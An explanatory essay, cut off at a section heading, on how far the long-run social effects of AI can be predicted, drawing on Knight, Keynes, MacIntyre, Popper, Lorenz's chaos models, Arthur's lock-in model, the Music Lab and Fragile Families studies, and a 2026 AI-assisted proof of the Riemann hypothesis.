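# Why the future of AI and society may be largely unknowable, and how far technical knowledge can help

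## What does it mean to call the future of AI and society unknowable?

Forecasters have much more evidence for some questions about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) than for others. One question is whether the best system at the end of next year will score above 90% on a particular benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with a fixed way of marking them. A forecaster can extend past scores, everybody will learn the answer on a known date, and some engineers may already have watched the next system in training. There is far less evidence about how most people will earn a living in 2060. That depends on inventions nobody has made, laws no parliament has debated and wars that may or may not happen, and "earning a living" may no longer be the right description of what people do.

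Many people conclude that the long-run future of AI and society is unknowable, even to those who build the systems. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, takes roughly this view in The Technium's *Our Uncertain Uncertainties*. He thinks that the people creating AI disagree as widely as onlookers do, and that severe uncertainty could last another ten to fifteen years. He lists ten signs that would mark such a period five years from now, including public quarrels between leading researchers over whether artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work) has arrived, though he says he is not predicting any of them. Still, making such a list requires some idea of what to look for. Other people go further and hold that those who understand the technology know something about which outcomes are likely. Whether these views conflict depends on what "unknowable"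 means.

### Senses of the word

A fact about the future is unknowable in practice if existing data and methods cannot reveal it, and unknowable in principle if no possible data and methods could. Unknowability in principle is much harder to establish. Lohse (2024), in *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, examined three arguments that social systems are unpredictable in principle and found that none of them succeeds. One comes from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that an organisation's reaction to an outside event, such as a tax reform, depends on internal structures created by its own earlier decisions, and that no outsider can know those structures closely enough to predict the reaction. Lohse replies that researchers do not need such close knowledge to make rough predictions. They find stable patterns in organisations without knowing the members' thoughts, and from these patterns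 they can judge which scenarios are likely, though not what an organisation will do in detail.

That answer depends on the difference between detail and outline, which matters just as much when forecasting 2060. A forecaster may have no idea which occupations will exist then but still be fairly sure that few people will make a living by copying figures from one paper form to another.

Forecast range, or how far ahead a prediction looks, also matters. Failure to foresee the labour market in 2060, 34 years from now, is no evidence that next year's benchmark score is equally hard to predict. Nor is predicting that score correctly evidence that we can foresee the labour market in 2060.

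Finally, "unknowable" can mean that nobody can be certain about the future, which almost everyone accepts, or that nobody has any information about it at all. The second claim is very strong. It implies that nobody can say whether office workers in 2060 are more likely to use computers or quill pens.

### Uncertainty, with and without numbers

Forecasters call uncertainty epistemic if more knowledge would remove it, and aleatory if it would remain no matter what anyone learned. For an outsider, uncertainty about a half-trained model's final score is largely epistemic, since the laboratory's staff may already have a good idea of it. The standard example of aleatory uncertainty is a roll of fair dice. Whether uncertainty is epistemic or aleatory doesn't determine whether anyone can quantify it, since the odds for dice are known exactly.

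In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. He wanted to explain business profit. A firm that knows the probability of every outcome can spread its losses over many ventures and treat them as a fixed cost, much as an insurer does, so measurable risk gives rise to no profit. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Entrepreneurial Profit*, a history of the idea, counts uncertainty as risk if the probabilities are "known or knowable", so odds that nobody has yet worked out still count as risk if somebody could work them out. Uncertainty for which no well-grounded probability is available is now called Knightian uncertainty.

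John Maynard Keynes gave the best-known examples of this kind of uncertainty in *The General Theory of Employment* (Keynes, 1937), an article defending his book of the previous year. He wrote that roulette was not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy was slightly uncertain, and the weather was moderately so. But he saw "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever" for the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years on, the obsolescence of a new invention, or the place of private wealth-owners in society in 1970. The last of these was 33 years away, and it closely resembles the question about earning a living in 2060.

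Keynes's examples differ in how uncertain they are, though, and a well-informed diplomat in 1937 probably had a better sense of the danger of war than someone who had never read a newspaper. People may have some information about an event even when they can't calculate its probability. Keynes also saw that people have to act anyway, and that one way they manage is by treating the present as a better guide to the future than past experience warrants.

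A forecaster who wants a number usually starts with a reference class, which is a set of past cases judged similar to the present one. The base rate is how often the event occurred among them. If ten earlier AI systems came close to some benchmark score and six of them, or their successors, passed it within a year, the base rate is 60%. The estimate depends mostly on the judgement of similarity, which is often unreliable for social questions. In *Prediction, history and political science*, Northcott attributes the difficulty of political prediction partly to causal fragility, meaning that a cause that produced an effect in one setting may well not produce it in the next.

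The Brier score measures the quality of a forecast as the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. An engineer who gives an 80% chance that the system will pass the mark scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it passes and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it fails. Someone who quotes the base rate of 60% scores 0.16 if it passes and 0.36 if it fails. If the system fails, the engineer gets the worse score despite knowing more, so distinguishing knowledge from luck requires scores from many questions.

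Suppose that, over a long run of questions, the engineer says 80% on half and 40% on the other half, and that she is well calibrated, meaning that her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Her average score is 0.16 on the first half and 0.24 on the second, or 0.20 overall. The person who says 60% every time is also perfectly calibrated, since 60% of the events happen, but he averages 0.24. Perfect foresight would score 0. The engineer's knowledge therefore closes one sixth of the gap between the base rate's score and a perfect one, which is a real advantage, though she is still wrong rather often.

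### The argument from contingency

The case for unknowability is stronger than a complaint about poor data. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. How AI changes society in the long run depends on ideas nobody has had yet, choices nobody has made yet, the moves people make against one another, and accidents.
2. Nobody can reliably predict these things from knowledge of the present.
3. At least some of them are contingent factors, that is, events or decisions that could easily have gone otherwise and that change what follows.
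4. People who understand how AI systems work can foresee such factors no better than anyone else.
5. So nobody, AI researchers included, can predict the long-run outcome.

The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre offers support for the claim that nobody can predict these things. In chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981), he described four sources of unpredictability in human affairs. According to a summary of the chapter in The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3*, he was challenging the authority that managers and officials draw from social science and its supposed laws.

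MacIntyre's account begins with conceptual innovation. To predict the invention of the wheel, a person would have to describe a wheel, and would thereby have invented it. MacIntyre takes this argument from the philosopher Karl Popper and restricts it to radically new concepts. It does not cover flying machines, because anyone familiar with birds and machines can combine the two ideas.

MacIntyre next argues that people cannot predict their own choices while they are still undecided. He considers a chess player whose identical twin always makes the same moves in the same endgame. On hearing that his brother faced this position yesterday, the player can predict that he will make "the same move as my brother", but he still cannot say whether he will move the knight or the bishop. An observer might predict a person's choice, but the observer also has undecided choices, cannot foresee how they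 will affect the person's choice, and to that extent cannot foresee what the person will do. The argument seems sound for observers who deal with the people they observe, such as a regulator forecasting what a laboratory will do. It is much weaker for an observer who keeps the forecast secret and does not interact with the people it concerns.

Strategic interaction makes prediction even harder, because each party tries to predict the others while keeping them from predicting it, and has reason to mislead outside observers too. MacIntyre adds that the players have no list in advance of who is playing. A moderately good player can win the board game of Gettysburg for the Confederate side, although Lee, a far better general, lost the battle. The board-game player knows which units will take part, on what ground and for how long, whereas Lee did not know that he was about to fight the Battle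 of Gettysburg. MacIntyre finds the same mistake in a 1968 computer simulation of the Vietnam War. After the Tet offensive upset its predictions, the simulation's makers discussed adding the factors behind Tet to future versions, as though a complete list of factors had existed beforehand.

The remaining source is pure accident: the molehill that killed William III, or the cold that led Napoleon to hand over command at Waterloo.

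This unpredictability does not require physical chance. MacIntyre imagines computers that exchange information, compete, cooperate and make decisions, and whose every movement an engineer could explain in electronic terms. He argues that they would still be subject to all four sources of unpredictability, including unexpected events such as a power failure. If he is right, someone could know exactly how a machine works without knowing what a society of such machines will do. That lends some support to the premise that technical people have no special insight into contingent factors.

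Earlier, in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), MacIntyre had concluded more drastically that attempts to explain social life scientifically are bound to fail. Morrison (1972) rejected this conclusion in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*. In *A Response to MacIntyre*, Taylor (1972) accepted much of the paper but traced the unpredictability to self-interpretation, because how people understand what they are doing is part of what makes an event what it is. Something similar may well apply to the question about 2060, since whether an activity counts as a job depends partly on what people take a job to be. In his essay for The Technium, Kelly likewise imagines that AI will force people to revise their idea of employment and how they measure it.

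The argument is weakest in claiming that these unpredictable things change what follows. MacIntyre's examples show that accidents can redirect great events, and his other sources of unpredictability show that surprises will keep coming, but neither shows that the effects of surprises usually last. If the founder of one AI laboratory had chosen another career, a rival might or might not have built much the same system a year later. The answer depends on how technologies and societies develop, which an argument about the concept of prediction cannot establish.

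### The counterargument

Those who think that expertise helps need not deny any of MacIntyre's four sources. Their argument starts from a lower standard of success:

1. To know something about an uncertain event, a person does not need certainty. It is enough to give better odds than an ignorant person would, over many such questions.
2. People with technical knowledge can forecast what AI systems will be able to do better than people without it.
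3. What AI systems can do is one of the causes of what happens to society, and makes some outcomes more likely than others.
4. The advantage in forecasting the systems does not vanish entirely on the way to the social outcome.
5. So technical knowledge gives better odds than ignorance on at least some questions about society.

Technical knowledge here means understanding how people build, train and measure AI systems, as distinct from knowledge of economies, institutions or history. A domain expert is a specialist in the subject of the forecast. For a forecast about wages, the domain expert may be a labour economist who has never trained a model.

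The two conclusions are compatible. The first is that nobody can reliably predict the long-run outcome, and the second is that a forecaster can still improve her odds of being right. The engineer with the average Brier score of 0.20 cannot tell anyone what will happen, but she beats the base rate. MacIntyre borrows from Machiavelli the idea of Fortuna, the power of the unforeseen in human life, and says that better knowledge can limit that power but not end it. Dallas Baptist University's *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, an outline of the book, includes his list of what people can predict: behaviour that follows a schedule, statistical regularities, and the ordinary causal effects of nature and social conditions.

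The two views conflict only if one side infers that experts know nothing because they can't be certain, or the other treats better odds as knowledge of what 2060 will be like. They still disagree about how much expertise improves forecasts, on which questions, and how far ahead. Even that is hard to settle for long-range questions like Keynes's, because the engineer's advantage appeared over many questions with known answers, and a single outcome in 2060 will be little evidence of anyone's forecasting skill.

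### From capability to social outcome

How much an AI researcher can help answer a question depends on which of four successive stages it concerns. Capability is what a system can do. Deployment is who puts it to use, for what and at what price. Institutional response is what courts, legislatures, employers, unions and schools then do about it. The social outcome is what happens to people's work, income and daily lives.

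Whether an AI system will draft contracts as well as a junior lawyer in two years is a question about capability, and an engineer is a sensible person to ask. Whether law firms will buy such a system also depends on its price, their clients and who pays when a clause turns out to be wrong. Professional bodies may require a qualified lawyer to sign every draft, or courts may refuse to enforce a contract that no person has read. The number of young people who earn a living as lawyers twenty years later depends on all of this, and on how much more legal work people want once it is cheap. The engineer's knowledge is still relevant to that number, because a system must be able to draft contracts before it can replace the people who do. But each step also calls for other people's knowledge and is another point at which MacIntyre's four sources of unpredictability can affect the outcome. Later steps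 can also influence earlier ones. For example, a legislature alarmed by unemployment among lawyers can restrict the next system before anyone has built it.

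## Why can small chance events decide how a technology and a society develop?

Many accidents, unlike MacIntyre's molehill, have effects that soon fade. If a power cut delays a laboratory's training run by a week, hardly anybody will notice the difference five years later. Whether an accident's effects fade or grow depends on the process it disturbs, and researchers have studied several processes in which small differences become large ones.

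### Errors that double

The best-known case comes from meteorology. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, studied a simplified model of a layer of fluid kept warmer at the bottom than at the top. The model has three equations and involves no chance, since each state exactly determines the next. In his simulation, the flow swung back and forth in slowly growing oscillations until about step 1,650, then changed direction at irregular intervals. Lorenz found that two starting states too close for anyone to tell apart would eventually lead to quite different flows. Because measurements are never perfect, nobody could predict such a fluid's state far in the future, even with the right equations.

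He used a much simpler rule to show how the error grows. The rule doubles a number between 0 and 1 and, if the original number was above one half, subtracts the result from 2. The same rule is then applied to each new result. If the starting number is 0.2, the eighth result is 0.8, but if it is 0.201, the eighth result is 0.544. The initial error of 0.001 doubles at each step, reaching 0.256 after eight steps.

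The same reasoning gives a limit on forecasting. Let δ be the error in the first measurement, λ the rate per day at which errors grow, and Δ the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful. After t days the error is δe^(λt). The forecast stops being useful after T days, when δe^(λT) = Δ. Dividing by δ and taking natural logarithms gives λT = ln(Δ/δ), and so

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Suppose errors double every two days. Then e^(2λ) = 2, so λ is about 0.35 per day. A forecaster who measures the temperature to within 0.05 degrees and can tolerate an error of 5 degrees has a ratio Δ/δ of 100, so she can forecast about 13.3 days ahead. With thermometers ten times as accurate, she can forecast 19.9 days ahead. Each tenfold improvement adds (1/λ) ln 10, or about 6.6 days. To forecast a year ahead, she would need an initial error of less than 10⁻⁵⁴ degrees.

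By this formula, better measurement always adds some time to the forecast, even if not much. In 1969 Lorenz proposed that the atmosphere might be less predictable than the formula implies. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows with many scales of motion* describes flows in which errors double faster in small eddies than in large ones, and spread from the small to the large. Each refinement of the measurements then adds less time than the one before. If the gains halved each time, for example, the forecaster would get 6.6 days, then 3.3, then 1.7, and all future improvements together would never add more than about 13 days. Such a limit would make the distant weather unknowable in principle, and not only in practice as the simple formula does.

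Meteorologists have questioned parts of this, mainly because Lorenz built his 1969 model on an equation for two-dimensional flow. Durran and Gingrich (2014) compared a modified version of the model with simulations of two winter storms. They suggested that errors in the large-scale picture, which people can hope to reduce, may often limit forecasts more than the smallest eddies do.

People often apply this idea to society, and a trivial event may indeed change the course of history. But the formula requires a list of the quantities that make up the state of the system, a rule that turns today's state into tomorrow's, and a value for λ. Nobody has any of these for a society, and a legislature can change the rule during the period being forecast. *Don't Feel Bad If You Can't Predict the Future*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM, argues that physical models work because nature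 repeats itself, while social outcomes depend on what people declare and commit themselves to, at times of their own choosing.

In 1963, Lorenz asked whether his results applied to the real atmosphere, and said that the limit on predicting the weather could conceivably be a few days or a few centuries. Lorenz (1975) repeated that, under the theory, predictability is eventually lost, but the theory doesn't show how quickly. An analogy with the weather therefore can't show how soon society becomes unpredictable. Some social disturbances also shrink, as when a rival firm fills the gap left by a bankrupt one. Lorenz also pointed out that the statistics of a turbulent flow are often regular even when its details are not, so even if the analogy were perfect, a forecaster could still predict some overall patterns in society.

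### The urn

A process is path dependent if its end state depends on the order of early events or, more loosely, on what happened to come first. A simple example is an urn named after the mathematician George Pólya. It starts with one red ball and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely.

The first draw is equally likely to be red or white. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one white, so the chance that the next draw is red is 2/3. If that is red too, the chance rises to 3/4. After two draws, the chance of two reds is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the chances of two whites and of one of each are also 1/3. After ten draws, every number of reds from zero to ten has the same probability, 1/11. With a fair coin, by contrast, five heads in ten tosses is 252 times as likely as ten heads.

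As the urn fills up, the share of red balls settles near a value that might be 0.31 in one run and 0.88 in another. Before the first draw, all final shares between 0 and 1 are equally likely. A person who knows the rule perfectly can therefore work out the probability of any range of final shares, such as the 10% chance that red ends up with more than nine tenths of the urn, but she can't predict the share in a particular run. Her best guess is 0.5, and the final share has a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 0.29. Studying the rule further won't improve her guess, because she already knows it completely.

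An observer can improve her forecast by watching the urn. Suppose eight of the first ten draws are red. The urn then holds nine red balls and three white, so the expected final share of red is 9/12 = 0.75, and the standard deviation has fallen to about 0.12. Red will end up in the majority with a probability of about 97%. She could not have learned this from any theory before the draws.

The forecaster has to wait for the early draws, and those draws affect the final share most. The first draw moves the expected final share to either 1/3 or 2/3, while a single draw from an urn that already holds a thousand balls makes a difference of about 0.001. By the time she can forecast the share well, later draws can do little to change it, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to steer a technology.

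### Technologies that win by being ahead

The economist W. Brian Arthur found something like this simple urn model in markets. His paper *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) models people choosing between technologies that improve as more people adopt them, a property economists call increasing returns. Returns can increase because makers learn from experience, or because people benefit from using what everyone else uses. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopaedia article on economic history, gives the example of railways, which gain more from a particular gauge when more of the lines they connect with use it too.

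Made-up numbers can illustrate the model. Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each buyer gets 10 points from the technology she prefers or 5 from the other, plus one point for every person who already uses the one she chooses. At first every buyer chooses the technology she prefers. But if one technology happens to get six users ahead, it is worth more even to people who prefer the other, so every later buyer chooses it and the market is locked in. The lead moves up and down at random, and it takes 36 buyers on average for either technology to get six ahead.

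In this model, the order of arrival alone can change the outcome. If the same 36 people had arrived alternately, one who prefers A and then one who prefers B, neither technology would have led by more than one user.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of increasing returns. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical note, treats technology A's lead over technology B as a random walk. Under increasing returns, the walk ends when it hits a barrier. Under diminishing returns, where each new user makes a technology less attractive to the next, the barriers push the lead back towards the middle. If A then gets ahead by luck, buyers turn to B, and the order in which people choose hardly affects the final shares. A forecaster should therefore find out which kind of returns a contest has before saying that chance will decide it.

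Arthur concluded that chance events can lock an economy into a technology that is not necessarily the most efficient. He also concluded that people cannot predict the winner from the usual knowledge of supply and demand, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies cannot easily undo the result. Buyers who try to guess the winner can strengthen the tendency toward lock-in, since they may adopt the leading technology earlier than they otherwise would. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns*, four leading journals rejected Arthur's paper over six years, although the theory later became standard for high-technology markets.

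In Arthur's model, a forecaster who knows that returns are increasing can predict that one technology will take almost the whole market, but not which one. A regulator worried about monopoly may well find it more useful to know that one technology will dominate than to know which one it will be.

### Was the keyboard a mistake?

The usual example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. IIASA, the research institute in Austria where Arthur developed his analysis, gives the standard account that QWERTY dominates even though it is not the most efficient layout, much as VHS videotape beat Beta, a technically better rival. In the longer version, typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. In this account, that kept the Dvorak keyboard of the 1930s, supposedly much faster, from replacing QWERTY.

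The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They argued that the evidence for the Dvorak keyboard's superiority was poor. A US Navy trial from the 1940s, often cited in its favour, had weak controls and probably involved Dvorak himself, and a government test in 1956 found no advantage that would justify retraining typists. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that if a rival technology is much better, somebody can make money by getting people to switch, for example by selling it below cost at first or offering free training. Large and obvious mistakes should therefore not last very long.

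Their criticism of the keyboard evidence seems strong, and QWERTY is probably a bad example of an inferior technology winning. The general argument is less convincing where nobody owns the better technology, or where users gain nothing unless they all switch together. Both arguments are about whether the winner is inferior, and neither shows that anyone could have predicted the winner. If two keyboards are equally good, chance can still decide which one wins, but the result doesn't matter much. For the long-run future of society, the worrying cases are those in which the alternatives would make people's lives very different, and the history of keyboards is little evidence of how common those cases are.

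### The same songs in eight worlds

History happens only once, so it is hard to tell how much luck contributed to a success. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got around this by running eight histories side by side. They set up a website, Music Lab, where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them from one to five stars and download any they liked. Neither a student-radio DJ nor the music editor of a website for teenagers recognised any of the bands.

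The 14,341 participants were mostly teenagers and young adults. A fifth saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people in each world each time. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made other people's choices much harder to ignore.

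The worlds had the same songs and the same kinds of people, so if everyone had chosen independently, a song's success should have differed only slightly between them. It differed more between worlds than between random halves of the group who couldn't see the counts. Success was also more unequal in all eight worlds than in that group, with popular songs more popular and unpopular ones less so. Both effects were larger in the second experiment. Salganik and colleagues concluded that knowing more about the songs or the listeners could not remove this unpredictability. If so, the uncertainty is aleatory, and a competent talent scout could still miss a hit.

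Better songs still did better on average, with quality measured by a song's popularity among the people who chose without seeing the counts. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. A good judge of music would have predicted the results better than someone guessing at random, mainly by ruling out the worst songs. An engineer who compares AI systems may be in a similar position. She can be fairly confident that a very poor system will not become the one everybody uses, but her knowledge may not help her much in predicting which of five good ones will.

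The experiment may understate or overstate how much social influence affects which technologies succeed. The researchers expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, which have advertisers and critics, than on their website. But more than half of their participants downloaded nothing, and those who downloaded a dull song lost very little. A hospital buying software has more reason to test it first, and testing makes the choice depend more on quality.

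The experiment also suggests why people underestimate luck. Someone who saw only one of the eight worlds would have found broad agreement about which songs were best, and would probably have attributed it to the quality of the songs.

### Predicting individual lives

Songs and technologies compete for users, but much of what people want to know about society concerns how individuals will fare. The most thorough test of how well that can be predicted is the Fragile Families Challenge. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) used a study of children born in large American cities around 2000 and asked other researchers to predict what had happened to the children by age 15. The six outcomes were the child's school grades and "grit", whether the family had been evicted, its material hardship, and whether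 the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training.

Participants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and ninth year. They also received the outcomes at age 15 for half the families to train their models. The organisers withheld outcomes for other families to score the predictions. Valid entries came from 160 teams, many of which used machine-learning methods.

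The organisers reported the results as R², which compares a set of predictions with the crude method of giving everybody the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the predictions) / (sum of squared errors from predicting the average).

Perfect predictions have an R² of 1. R² is 0 if the predictions are no more accurate than predicting the average every time, and negative if they are less accurate. For an event that either happens or doesn't, R² is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the score from always predicting the base rate. The imaginary engineer's Brier score averaged 0.20 and the base rate's averaged 0.24, so the engineer's R² is 1 − 0.20/0.24, or about 0.17.

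The best entries in the Challenge scored 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.19 means that squared errors fell by 19%, so the typical error fell by only about 10%, because the square root of 0.81 is 0.9.

A simple baseline did nearly as well as the winning entries and better than many of the others. It was an ordinary regression on four variables chosen by an expert: the mother's ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured when the child was nine. All the teams tended to go wrong on the same children, and their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, so it is hard to blame the errors on any particular method.

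With only six outcomes, the organisers might have happened to choose difficult ones. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, have since tried 484 outcomes from the same study, with thousands of models for each. Their preliminary results, which use half of the data, are similar. The median R² was 0.03, and for the median outcome the full procedure improved on a single-variable regression by only 0.01. Some outcomes were much easier to predict. R² was 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income, so at least some of people's social circumstances can be predicted.

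Parents were also easier to predict than their children, with a median R² of 0.11 against 0.02. The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reports a similar pattern in scientific careers, with larger prediction errors for junior scientists than for senior ones. Lives would show this pattern if they resembled the urn, in which the early draws change the final share most. The evidence is only suggestive, because Cantrell and colleagues say they can't separate the stage of life from other differences between parents and children.

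### Why the predictions failed

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) went back and interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They divided the error in predicting grades into irreducible error and learning error. Children with identical answers on every variable in the survey will still have different grades, and no method can tell them apart using those variables. Irreducible error is the spread of grades within such a group. Learning error is the gap between the predicted grade and the group's true average.

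The interviews suggested several sources of irreducible error. Bella had a happy childhood until her father died unexpectedly, after the last survey used for prediction. Her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. Charles attended school online. In the term for which the study recorded his grades, he worked in the basement, where he often played video games, and his average was 1.75, compared with the best model's prediction of 3.15. His mother stopped him from working there, and his grades recovered. Lola's average was 3.75, higher than the predicted 3.04. One likely reason, which no survey question had captured, is that an elderly neighbour got her ready for school every morning at a time when her mother was unreliable.

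"Irreducible" is slightly misleading here, because it means only that the uncertainty can't be reduced with the given variables. Some of that uncertainty was epistemic, since Lola's neighbour already existed when the surveys took place and a researcher could have asked about her. The death of Bella's father came later, and perhaps nobody could have known about it when she was nine.

Adding more questions reduces the irreducible error but can increase the learning error, unless the number of cases grows too. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two possible values, there would be far more combinations of answers than people who have ever lived. A researcher who cut the list to 1,000 variables and considered them only singly and in pairs would still have to estimate 500,500 quantities from about 2,000 children. Predicting how AI will change society is an extreme case of this problem,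 because there are a great many possible causes and only one world to learn from.

The interviews don't show how often each kind of surprise matters. Lundberg and colleagues deliberately chose many children whose grades the best model had got badly wrong, and the cause of a bad term is always easier to find afterwards. To limit this second problem, they made sure the person leading each interview did not know the child's predicted or actual grades.

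### Individuals and totals

Society as a whole can be more predictable than the individuals in it. Lundberg and colleagues note that researchers can estimate a group's average well even when its members vary a great deal. Suppose that each of 10,000 families has a 5% chance of eviction next year, independently of the others. Nobody can say which families will lose their homes, but the expected number is 500, with a standard deviation of about 22, so a forecast of between 450 and 550 will almost certainly be right. The results of Cantrell and colleagues show a weak version of the same effect. Scales that combined several survey questions had a median R² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for the other outcomes.

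The calculation works only if the families' luck is independent. In Music Lab, visitors' choices weren't independent, because each download influenced later visitors, so the choices of 700 people did not average out into the same chart every time. For the same reason, the choices of Arthur's buyers don't average out. Independence also fails when one cause affects everyone at once. If a government bans evictions during an epidemic, the number of evictions may drop from 500 to almost none, and a forecaster with data on a million families would be just as wrong as one with data on ten thousand. The future number of lawyers may be quite easy to forecast if it depends mainly on thousands of separate decisions by firms and students. But if most firms buy the same contract-drafting system, or if one court decides that its contracts are void, the number will depend on a few events that don't average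 out.

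## Can anyone predict discoveries not yet made, or how people will react to a prediction?

A discovery can affect a whole society at once, and so can a forecast that enough people believe. Some philosophers have concluded from this that the future of society is unknowable in principle. They argue that nobody can describe a discovery before making it, and that people who hear a prediction may act in ways that make it false.

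### Popper's argument

MacIntyre borrowed his argument about the wheel from Karl Popper, whose own conclusion was much broader. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper attacked historicism, his word for the idea that social scientists can find laws of history and use them to foretell its course. Marxism was his main example. He had criticised historicism for years as a poor method, but he now claimed to have refuted it "for strictly logical reasons". The argument has five steps:

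1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical science of history to match theoretical physics.
5. Historicists are therefore attempting something impossible.

Popper thought that even people who regard ideas as by-products of economic conditions would have to accept step 1. The argument depends mostly on step 2. To defend it, he imagined a scientist or calculating machine trying to predict its own future results. To state tomorrow's result today, the predictor would have to finish tomorrow's work today, so the result would no longer be a future one. If the work took until tomorrow, the prediction would come too late. Popper held that this applies to predictors of any complexity,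 including a whole society of them exchanging information. If he is right, even a very capable AI forecaster couldn't state its own next discoveries in advance.

Step 3 sounds more sweeping than Popper intended. He said that the argument applies to history only to the extent that new knowledge influences it, and that social scientists can still make conditional predictions. One of his examples was that a country cannot introduce tariffs on food and reduce the cost of living at the same time. In a 1948 lecture, *Prediction and Prophecy in the Social Sciences*, he explained that astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally and far ahead because the solar system, unlike modern society, is isolated from outside disturbance and repeats itself.

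The philosopher Peter Urbach rejected Popper's case in *Is Any of Popper's Arguments Against Historicism Valid?* (1978). An article in Mises Wire sets aside the objection that Marx described tendencies and not certainties, and questions whether Popper's argument works against any view that claims to predict the course of history. Step 2 seems to be the weak point, because "predicting the growth of knowledge" can mean two things. Popper's reasoning rules out stating what a discovery will be, but not predicting that somebody will make a certain discovery, and roughly when.

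### Predicting that someone will solve a problem

Mathematics provides a recent example. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude, the company's AI system. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed among the whole numbers. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later. The proof is too long for any person to check. But Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written Lean's checker in several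 languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another.

Anyone who wrote out this proof in October would have proved the hypothesis then, so Popper was right to that extent. But a person could have correctly predicted in October that an AI system would help to prove it by the end of 2027, without knowing any of the argument. To give good odds, she mainly needed to know how fast AI systems were improving at mathematics. Scores on FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, suggested how fast that was.

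Knowing the problem itself may have helped less. Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the hypothesis, "really did not see this coming at all", according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*. He also doubted that any human was about to find the proof. One specialist's surprise is weak evidence about specialists in general, but someone who had followed human attempts for decades would plausibly judge the chances of a proof by how those attempts were going.

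The base rate would have misled a forecaster too. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven problems, including this one. By August 2026 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. At that rate, the chance of another solution in any given three months would be about 1%. In the next three months, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a solution to the problem about the equations of fluid flow, and Alpöge announced his. Neither has yet met the institute's test, which requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal and two years of scrutiny, and mathematicians had not fully vetted the OpenAI proof when Alpöge announced his. Still, the record of people working without AI was clearly the wrong basis for a forecast.

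Some people also had better information than the public. In August, Anthropic said that an unreleased version of Claude had improved a long-standing result related to the hypothesis, but stressed that this was not a proof of it. A laboratory's staff may know about a result months before the public does, a difference that Popper leaves out by treating society as one large predictor. Outsiders may therefore credit a forecast to foresight when the forecaster had inside information.

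People can give odds only on questions that somebody can state, and mathematicians had been asking this one for 167 years. In 2000 nobody could have asked how banks would protect themselves against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to an AI system in a web page or an email, because the systems that made the question meaningful did not exist. Popper's argument is strongest for such cases, and MacIntyre restricted it to them.

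Knowing that someone will solve a problem also reveals little about what will follow. Alpöge said that he had not yet mastered all the mathematics in his own proof. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who checked the code on his computer, expects his colleagues to spend years working out how to apply the proof, according to Eisenstadt and Metz in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*. The same is true of more practical discoveries. Someone might correctly predict that an AI system will draft contracts as well as a junior lawyer without knowing whether it will run on a laptop or only in a data centre. Any small firm can own a system that runs on a laptop, but if the system needs a data centre, a few companies may control the supply of legal work.

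### Predictions that change what they predict

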